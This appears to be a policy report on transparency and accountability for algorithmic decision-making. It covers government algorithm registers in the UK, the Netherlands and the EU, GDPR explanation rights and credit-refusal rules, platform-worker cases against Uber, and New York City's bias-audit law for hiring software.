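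Participants wanted more information when more was at stake. Few minded about the car park. They worried most about the job interview, and gave its software an average trust score of 3.9 out of 10. They wanted applicants to know about the software before deciding whether to apply.

In the second round, 22 of the 32 participants said that information for individuals about decisions that directly affect them mattered most. Three chose detailed information for experts, journalists and charities. Some participants later warmed to the idea of providing information to these intermediaries, once they had seen the full information, realised how much work it would be to read and admitted that they would not read it. The sample is far too small to generalise from, and BritainThinks warns against doing so.

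BritainThinks expected a register to raise public understanding and trust only slightly, because few people would know to look for it. Letters, signs and local announcements seemed more promising.

The British form kept the two tiers, but the participants had asked for the first to be a short message sent to them, and it became a short summary at the top of a web page that they would have to find. An official quoted in the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* describes tier one as a concise account of what a tool does and why, and tier two as the technical detail. Both go into the same central register.

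A member of the ATRS team defended the arrangement to Arriagada and Garrido by citing the same research. The team member argued that people like to know the information is available because experts can examine it and raise the alarm. This fairly describes what many participants said, but the reassurance is justified only if some expert reads the entries, and the government cannot guarantee that by itself.

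### The British register becomes compulsory

Few public bodies published records voluntarily. The Government Digital Service, which runs the standard, had published 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them in the previous twelve months and six in the two and a half years before that. The number rose because of a requirement, announced on 6 February 2024, that central government publish a record for each relevant tool. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, reports that the total had reached 125 by April 2026.

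The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments to publish a record, from the pilot stage onwards, for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting people or that the public interacts with directly. Whether a tool needs a record depends on how it is used. A program that turns handwriting into text needs no record when archivists use it on old documents, but it probably does when a department uses it to read application forms, because an applicant with unusual handwriting might lose out. The policy excludes AI assistants that civil servants use to summarise their own meetings, and models that forecast demand for a service but are not used to make decisions about individuals.

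Exemptions follow freedom-of-information law. Officials should publish what they would release if someone requested the full record. If a detail would help people cheat the system or would damage national security, they should normally describe it more vaguely or mark the field as exempt. Suppliers' trade secrets can also justify leaving something out, but under the policy departments should not use this reason too freely and should make suppliers expect disclosure from the start. Departments should omit the whole record only when the government could not even admit that the tool exists. According to the policy, such cases should be unusual, but outsiders cannot check this because the tools' existence is secret.

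It is hard to say whether 125 records is a lot, because the government has no complete list of its AI tools to check the register against. In December 2025, departments finished publishing records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March of that year. The exercise left out the many agencies at arm's length from ministers, as well as any tool that departments had adopted or discovered since March, so the Government Digital Service goes too far when it says on its public roadmap that this gives "a full picture" of algorithms in central government services. Two months later, the technology minister Ian Murray told Parliament in the written answer *Government Departments* (2026) that no single mandatory system counts every AI tool in use. Eleven days earlier, when asked whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, Murray had pointed to the ATRS, so the register is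 the nearest thing the government has to a list.

The duty is also set by policy, not law. Murray explained that the government enforces it by requiring teams to commit to publishing a record before it approves spending on a relevant tool. This gives officials a real reason to comply, which a voluntary standard never did. However, a team may still fail to publish the record after committing to it, and the check doesn't apply to teams that request no new spending.

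The duty to publish records applies only to central government. English councils and local police forces don't have to publish them, though a few councils do. Records would therefore not usually be compulsory for two of the three examples that BritainThinks gave its participants, the police system and the local car park.

### Readers and trust in the UK

The British design depends on expert readers, and there are some signs that they exist. The Public Law Project (2024), a legal charity, keeps its own Tracking Automated Government register and referred the government to it in a letter about the standard. The official website displays one record at a time, so Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* combines 136 records from 73 public bodies into a single collection. It points out that separate pages hide the pattern across disclosures. A researcher can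 now find out, for example, which departments disclose most without opening every record. Gavin Freeguard, a policy associate at the campaign group Connected by Data, told the Open Government Partnership that organisations like his can use the records to explain to the public where the government relies on algorithms, though he did not think that publishing them was enough to earn trust.

According to the government's roadmap, the Government Digital Service evaluated in March 2026 how well the records increase public understanding of the government's algorithms and trust in them. The roadmap states that the evaluation "provided insights" but does not report them. It describes the method as an analysis of published records and does not mention asking any readers. Such an analysis could show whether the records are clearly written, but not whether reading one increases anyone's trust in the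 government or whether it should.

If a register entry honestly reports that a tool often makes mistakes, a reader who then trusts the tool less has understood the entry. A public body that judged its register only by how much people trust its tools would have a reason to write reassuring entries.

Most people are probably still unaware of the tools. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a British parliamentary report published in September, found that people often do not know when AI is used in ways that affect their rights. The committee looked at companies as well as public authorities, so its finding is not specific to the register. But it is what one would expect if almost nobody receives the short message that the 2021 participants had put first.

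### What the Dutch register leaves out

The Netherlands has a much larger register without a comparable mandate. On 5 June 2026, the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions, up from 1,034 the previous July, and 513 participating organisations. The total is a poor measure of how much of the risk the register covers. Only 41 descriptions concerned AI systems classed as high-risk, while 653 concerned "impactful" algorithms and 757, more than half, fell under "other".

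The dashboard lists the bodies that have published nothing, a feature other registers would do well to copy. Of the 342 municipalities, 58 had not joined and 89 had joined without publishing a description. Of the 25 regional public health services, 22 had not joined. Amsterdam had 69 entries and Utrecht 45. Maastricht and Zwolle, both sizeable cities, had none, while the small municipality of Asten had 13. Asten is unlikely to use more algorithms than Maastricht. A resident of Maastricht can't tell from the register whether the city has no algorithms to report or has not reported them, but she can see that it has published nothing and ask the council why.

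In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the government's spending and performance, asked central government organisations which AI systems they had and found 5 percent of those systems in the Dutch register. Britain has no such comparison. Some of the missing systems may not have needed an entry, for example because they were experiments or served only internal purposes, but even a generous allowance for these leaves a large gap. The register has grown a good deal since then, but it may not cover a larger share of systems, because the number of AI systems in government has presumably grown as well.

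The Dutch data protection authority has called for registration to be compulsory. The British register grew from six records to 59 in the year after registration became a requirement, which suggests that a requirement leads to more entries. The figures don't measure whether those entries are complete or accurate. Checking that requires a body like the Court of Audit to compare the register with the algorithms actually in use.

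### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act will create a legal duty to register high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who receives a benefit, a job or a place at a school. The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules for these systems until 2 December 2027. Developers will have to register a system in an EU database before they sell it. Public authorities will have to register that they are using it and add summaries of their assessments of its effects on people's rights.

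The Act also bars public authorities from using a high-risk system that is missing from the database. Procurement officers will therefore have to consult the database as part of their job, whether or not the general public does, and a developer that has failed to register risks losing a sale.

The public will be able to see only part of the database, because systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open. People whose benefits depend on an algorithm will be able to look it up, as will their lawyers, but asylum seekers will not be able to look up the systems used in their cases.

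## Can a person use the explanation of an automated decision?

A loan applicant cannot learn from a register why a bank turned her down. In the European Union, she can often demand an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. She usually wants to find out whether the decision was wrong and how to get it changed.

### The right to "meaningful information"

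Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. If the organisation uses automated decision-making, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide similar information without being asked, but generally around the time they obtain the data, when there may be no decision to explain.

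The right is closely tied to Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

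None of these articles contains the phrase "right to explanation". The GDPR's preamble mentions an explanation, but a preamble does not create rights by itself, and lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on EU law written before the decisive ruling, reports that most academics and data protection authorities thought it did and based it on Article 15.

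### Who decides when a company buys the score?

Many companies buy credit scores from an agency instead of calculating their own. This used to make it hard to get an explanation, because a bank could point out that its own staff made the final decision, and the agency could reply that it only supplied a number. The bank also couldn't explain a formula it had never seen.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, closed much of this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* says the court ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract. The applicant can therefore demand an explanation from the agency, which knows how the score works.

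The ruling does not help someone if an official gave their case real thought and treated the score as one factor among several. Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these cases, because it gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI systems even if a person made the final choice. According to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, the deployer must explain only the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, which is less than the GDPR requires. Metikoš and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, write that the new right leaves many legal questions open and suggest using the GDPR cases to answer them.

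### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading GDPR case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the court papers as CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had run an automated check and found that she could not be relied on to pay.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain. The agency went to court instead, arguing that its trade secrets allowed it to withhold any further information. It had already sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court decided that this was not enough for her to understand how the score was produced.

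There was also good reason to doubt the information. The agency sent CK a score that showed very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal had rated her unfit for a €10 contract.

CK had won, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the judgment. It said the agency had already complied, although the agency had disclosed nothing further since the judgment. CK sued again, and this time the court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert said CK should get the data about her that went into the score, the formula, the value the formula gave each item, and the ranges within which different answers earned the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

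The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires. The CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) that people are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. Because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", the agency had to account for the profile that had led to the refusal, including why it differed from the score that CK had been shown. A company must explain even a complex system, and the person must be able to tell which of her data the company used.

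The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is a sufficient explanation, because an ordinary person could not follow them. For a profile like CK's, it suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU presented this as one acceptable answer, so companies may choose another equally clear form.

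In *Dun & Bradstreet*, Metikoš calls the ruling a pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest AI decisions, partly because it excludes in-depth technical information. The criticism has some merit. CK, or someone helping her, could have recalculated the score from the expert's list. Given only a short explanation in plain language, she would largely have to trust the agency, which had already sent her a score that did not match its own decision. She has a separate right to a copy of her data, including the profile itself, so she can at least check the facts and the result. The ruling also doesn't stop a company from attaching the formula to a readable explanation.

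### Who gets to see a trade secret?

Dun & Bradstreet also invoked trade secrecy. Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. Austrian law generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, but the CJEU ruled that national law cannot settle the question in advance.

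The arrangement lets an official compare what a company tells its customers with what its system does. However, it works only if somebody brings a case, and Metikoš considers the balancing procedure burdensome. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for the more than five years between CK's first victory in court and the CJEU's ruling, which sent the case back to Vienna.

### One refusal, four answers

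The form of an explanation determines what an applicant can do with it. Suppose a lender uses this score and accepts anyone with at least 50 points:

score = 40 + (monthly income in euros ÷ 100) + (2 × years at current address) − (12 × missed payments in the past two years) − (0.2 × percentage of card limit in use)

An applicant earns €2,400 a month and moved into her flat a year ago. She owes €1,600 on a credit card with a limit of €2,000, so she is using 80 percent of it. Her file shows one missed payment, but this is an error because she paid that bill on time. Her score is 40 + 24 + 2 − 12 − 16 = 38, and the lender refuses her.

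The lender could explain the refusal in any of these ways, all of them true to its records.

| Type of answer | What the lender writes |
|---|---|
| Formula | The equation above and the pass mark of 50 |
| Main reasons | Your card balance is high for your limit, and your file shows a missed payment. |
| Counterfactual explanation | If your file had shown no missed payment, you would have scored 50 and we would have accepted you. |
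| Comparison with other applicants | We accepted 30 of the last 100 applicants who had lived at their address for less than two years, and 590 of the last 900 who had lived there longer. |

The formula is the most powerful answer for someone who is comfortable with arithmetic. If she enters her own figures, with no missed payments, she gets 50 and realises that the lender must have something different on file, but she has to request her data to find out what. The formula also shows her every way to raise her score, and that the lender gives two points for each year at an address, a rule she might contest as unfair to tenants and recent immigrants. But real models can have hundreds of interacting inputs, and she couldn't do this with one of those.

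The main reasons let her spot the false entry at once, but she cannot tell from them whether correcting it will be enough, or how much of her card debt she would have to repay. If she repaid €400, she would gain only four points and the lender would refuse her again. She also learns nothing about the address rule.

The counterfactual explanation tells her that correcting one entry will get her the loan. No other explanation would have been more useful to her, but she was lucky to get it. The lender could just as truthfully have written that she would have passed with an income of €3,600, with seven years at her address, or with a card balance of €400, because each of these changes is also worth exactly 12 points. If the lender had chosen income, she would never have found out about the mistake.

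Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 to help people understand an automated decision, contest it and get a better result next time. One counterfactual will rarely do all three, so the lender should give several, including at least one for each kind of data it used. It should also say how long they will remain valid, because if the applicant cuts her card balance to €400 and the lender meanwhile raises its pass mark to 55, it will turn her down again.

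The comparison doesn't help her correct anything, because it contains no information about her file. It might help a lawyer who suspects that the lender treats recent immigrants unfairly, since the lender accepted 30 percent of people who had moved recently and about 66 percent of the others. But this gap would only be a lead, because people who have just moved may also have lower incomes or more debt.

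The best reply to this applicant would include a copy of the data, the main reasons and several counterfactuals. The CJEU's ruling does not prevent a lender from sending all three.

### Do explanations help people contest decisions?

Most experiments with people affected by decisions have measured what they think of an explanation, which is easier to measure than whether they can use it.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues showed 267 participants a loan application scenario, varying whether it included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. Participants rated the information they received as fairer when there was an explanation, and the procedure as fairer when there was a way to contest the decision. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. Both kinds of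 fairness independently improved participants' overall opinion, so a lender could seem fairer by adding an explanation even if it offered no appeal.

An explanation might not need content to gain people's trust. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food. One group got real explanations, another got none, and a third got sentences that had the form of an explanation but conveyed no information. The empty explanations produced a similar level of trust to the real ones. Thirty people in three groups are too few to show that the two are equally persuasive, and a meal suggestion matters much less than a loan. But the result is a good reason not to treat trust as proof that an explanation works.

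*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared four styles of explanation in three experiments. The styles were close to the lender's options above, and included the influence of each input, the changes that would alter the result, and a similar past case. The style affected people's judgements of a decision's justice mainly when they could compare several styles. People who saw only one responded more to the situation itself. Real applicants almost always see only one, so it is hard for them to notice when a different explanation would have helped them more.

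None of these experiments required participants to find a mistake in their own file and get it corrected. A more useful trial would plant an error in some participants' records, give them different explanations, and count how many found the error and won an appeal. It should also check whether trust falls when the decision is wrong, since the applicant with the false missed payment might well rate a polite letter about her income as clear and fair.

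### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before AI became a public concern. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant the outcome. If it refuses her, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying only that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

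Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, so nobody has to argue about how strongly the lender relied on a score. But the applicant gets less information. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short.

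The commentary also allows more than one way of choosing the main reasons. For example, a lender may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. This choice can change the reasons given in the letter. Suppose that applicants in the earlier example, on average, earn €3,000, have lived at the same address for four years, use 30 percent of their card limit and have 0.25 missed payments. The refused applicant falls furthest behind on card use (10 points) and missed payments (9 points). Suppose that the averages for those who only just pass are €2,000, five years, 70 percent and 0.5 missed payments. Compared with them, she falls furthest behind on time at her address (8 points) and missed payments (6 points). The lender could therefore truthfully tell her either to pay down her card or to stay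 at her current address, even though her score and file are the same in both cases.

The American system is better at helping people act on a false entry. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on a credit report to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant has 60 days to request a free copy, and the agency generally has 30 days to investigate an entry she disputes. A notice that lists only "missed payment" may be enough to start this process.

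Complex models make it harder to give accurate reasons, since a lender may not know which inputs mattered most. In two circulars, issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, wrote that a lender cannot use a model's complexity as an excuse for vague reasons, or tick the nearest item on a sample form if the real reason is something else. A circular is only the Bureau's reading of the law, and a new director can withdraw it. The duty to give specific reasons would remain, because it comes from the Act and the regulation, which make no exception for complex models.

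### The drivers who asked Uber and Ola

A refused borrower can try another lender, but drivers who lose their account with a ride-hailing company lose income immediately. Several of these drivers have tested how far the GDPR can help them.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases against Uber and Ola, an Indian competitor. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, brought the cases on behalf of members of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, and a driver in Portugal. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*, four drivers challenged Uber's closure of their accounts, six wanted data from Uber, and three wanted data from Ola. The court treated several kinds of decision as automated, including allocating rides, setting prices, calculating a "fraud probability score" and closing accounts.

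Uber argued that staff in Kraków had investigated each suspicion of fraud by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court was not convinced that this was much more than a symbolic act. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before Uber closed their accounts, and Uber could not show cases in which such a conversation had affected the outcome. Without this part of the ruling, any company could escape the duty to explain by having an employee click "confirm".

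The court ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons and challenge them. It did not accept trade secrets as grounds for refusing all disclosure. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch legal commentary, says the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information.

Six months later, two of the drivers who had lost their accounts still had no adequate explanation. The ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that Uber had sent them only more details about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, with no upper limit. The judge thought Uber might be deliberately withholding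 information to avoid giving insight into its business model. The union was a party to the dispute, and its account omits a finding in Uber's favour. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that the court found Uber had sufficiently explained a third driver's dismissal.

The drivers obtained a strong judgment, one adequate explanation and, for two people, a large sum of money. They had the support of a union, a specialist organisation and lawyers, which a driver acting alone would not have had.

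A separate complaint had more effect on Uber's practice. In 2020 the French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists the fines that followed. The first, in December 2023, was €10 million for failing to inform drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly because the company's software had, without human involvement, suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings and in some cases permanently closed their accounts over ratings.

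The European Data Protection Board reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that the case covers incidents from 2018 to 2022 and that Uber has since stopped the violations. The Board also lists insufficient information about profiling among the reasons for the larger fine. Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that the fine was disproportionate and that its policies include human review (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

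The fine for a lack of transparency alone was about one eightieth of the fine that also punished the decisions themselves. The authority could punish the decisions because the GDPR restricts automated decisions as well as requiring companies to explain them. Even a clear explanation would not have made the suspensions lawful. Drivers' groups now make the same argument about pay. In a collective claim against Uber, the Dutch foundation WIE International contends that setting fares and allocating rides automatically also breaches Article 22.

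### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 wrote many of the drivers' demands into law for everyone who works through an app, about 43 million people by the European Commission's count. It requires companies to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them and make decisions about them. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) emphasises that only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Companies must also consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, and may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state.

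The directive connects the explanation to a remedy more firmly than the GDPR does. A company that restricts, suspends or closes an account must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, without waiting for a request. The worker can ask for a review, and the company must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it or pay compensation. The rules on explanation and review cover decisions that software supports as well as those it makes alone, so a company can't avoid them by adding a token human check.

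Mistakes may be common, which would make quick reviews very important. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third reported that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. These results are self-reported and may not hold in the EU, but even a much lower rate of wrongful deactivation would leave many people without income.

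Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, which draws on a survey by the news site EUobserver. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had already met parts of the directive. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) lists Germany among the countries without a published draft in late September. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions fear some governments will use the process to weaken existing labour law.

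The delay harms workers directly because they generally cannot rely on an EU directive against a private company until national law implements it. A courier in Berlin whose account closes tomorrow still has her rights under the GDPR, but she will have to ask for the explanation herself and may first have to prove that the decision was automated.

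## What happened when New York employers had to publish bias audits?

Finding out whether hiring software rejects women more often than men means comparing the results of many applicants, not explaining one decision. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect on 5 July 2023, requires employers to pay for such a comparison every year and publish the results. The city was the first government to require bias audits of commercial AI systems.

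### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to screen people for a job or promotion, but only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, software meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

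An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates in the city ten business days before it uses the tool on them. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) explains that candidates may only ask for another procedure, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out. The employer can refuse unless another law, such as one protecting disabled applicants, requires it to agree, and a candidate it refuses can avoid the tool only by not applying.

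The fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation can cost at most $547,500 a year. The law does not specify whether each applicant counts as a separate violation. Only the employer, as the deployer, has to pay, because a city has little power over developers based elsewhere.

### Calculating an impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose software screens 100 men and 100 women and selects 50 men and 30 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.3, so the impact ratio for women is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Auditors also calculate it for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

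American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. An employer may be able to justify a lower ratio, and a court may still find its hiring unlawful if the ratio is higher. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied and can keep using the tool, unless someone brings a case under another discrimination law.

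Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. The auditor of such a tool compares the share of each group that scored above the median, although employers often set a much higher cutoff. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 70 of them are men, the selection rates are 14 percent for men and 6 percent for women, which gives a ratio of 0.43.

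### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio does not measure whether the software picks people who are good at the job. An employer that chose applicants at random would get ratios close to 1, provided it had enough applicants. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all the published audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In some, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few real applications for a meaningful audit, and 16 percent of the reports relied on it.

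Most reports used real applications, but an auditor may pool them from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the employer that selected 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women joins a pool in which other employers selected 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women. The pooled ratio is 0.96, and the employer can publish that figure although its own ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. They thought that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, which all covered tools from the developer HireVue, probably included results from the same analyses.

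Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, because rates based on a handful of people are unreliable. But in a large pool, the rule also covers much bigger groups. With 10,000 applications, an auditor could omit a group of 190 people. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, this rule removed 20 percent of the ratios, most of them for indigenous groups.

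The calculation also leaves out applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and 83 percent of the audits had such gaps. Suppose software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and also screens 50 people who did not state their sex. The published ratio for women would be 0.9. If all 50 were women and the software rejected every one, the true rate for women would be 45 out of 150, and the ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many records were incomplete, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, and when they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 percent.

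Local Law 144 audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the first federal case about algorithmic bias in hiring, which concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. A Local Law 144 audit would not have revealed this age bias.

Auditors even calculated the ratios differently. Dividing by the highest selection rate never gives a ratio above 1, but 54 percent of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. The auditors apparently disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

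### 155 students look for the audits

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits as job seekers would, for a study by Wright and colleagues. They had up to 30 minutes per employer to look through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

The students found the search slow and frustrating. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. Some employers had put the documents in a page footer or a careers FAQ, among privacy notices and diversity statements. Only 31 percent of the documents that students thought might be audits were audits.

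These low numbers don't prove that most employers were breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use hiring software, or may use it in a way the law does not cover. It may still be waiting for an auditor, or have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. It may also have sent its notices by email, which the students would have missed because they did not submit applications. Or it may be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Researchers therefore cannot work out what share of the employers covered by the law have complied.

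The sample was also unrepresentative of the city. It consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the researchers drew it from a list that included companies they already knew had published audits. If anything, this made audits look more common than they were.

### How employers decided whether the law covered them

The consumer organisation Consumer Reports sent the employers a survey on the researchers' behalf. Of the 26 that completed it, 23 said the law did not apply to them. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists, whose accounts help explain how so many employers could reach this conclusion. Many of the interviewees blamed the law's phrase "substantially assist".

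Under the city's definition, whether an employer needs an audit depends on how much weight it gives the software. Suppose two companies buy the same program for scoring CVs. One bases its shortlist 40 percent on the score, 30 percent on experience and 30 percent on a phone interview, so it needs an audit. The other gives the interview 40 percent and the score 35 percent, so it doesn't. Applicants cannot see these weights or formally challenge the employer's view of them. Some employers also told candidates that they did not rely solely on such tools, but that isn't enough to exempt them from the law.

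Campaign groups had predicted the problem, and in comments on the draft rules they frequently asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test. Industry asked the city to keep the test, and it was kept. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted told Groves and colleagues that AI developers and large employers had lobbied for a weaker definition.

Employers that accepted that the law covered them still had to obtain data for the audit. The hiring tool's developer often held the data, which the law did not require it to share, and some auditors encountered non-disclosure agreements. One auditor described a client that had no record of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, because about half of Americans are. Another said that someone acting in bad faith could easily choose rows of data that "would give stellar results".

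### Why so few bad results appeared

Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed by Groves's team said that, in their experience, many of the available tools, and perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It did not reply when the researchers contacted it.

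A company's lawyers might well advise it to keep a bad audit private. A rejected applicant or the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could use a low ratio as evidence in a discrimination case, which may cost the company far more than the city's fine. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers withheld bad results for this reason, but the published figures are what one would expect if they had.

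In the larger collection, 53 percent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues analysed had at least one ratio below 0.8, whereas in the earlier study 2.3 percent of ratios were that low. Much of the difference may come from counting audits instead of ratios. The earlier study's 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3 percent of ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. Every low ratio in the larger collection came from a comparison by race, either alone or combined with sex.

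### The State Comptroller checks the city's work

The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In June 2025 the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, testified that it had not received a significant number of them. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, counts two complaints in the law's first two years. Candidates could complain about a missing audit only if they knew the employer needed one.

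The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement in December 2025. The most detailed description of the review is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an article for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits. The Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to send the complaint to the employer accused of the violation. The staff made only 12 test calls, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, so the percentage is rough. But if even half of such calls fail to reach the department, a low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers are complying.

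The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. According to DLA Piper, the department's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

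Even the higher count leaves out the employers that matter most, those that used hiring software and published nothing. The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The lists gave the department a starting point but could not identify these employers.

### What the city did next

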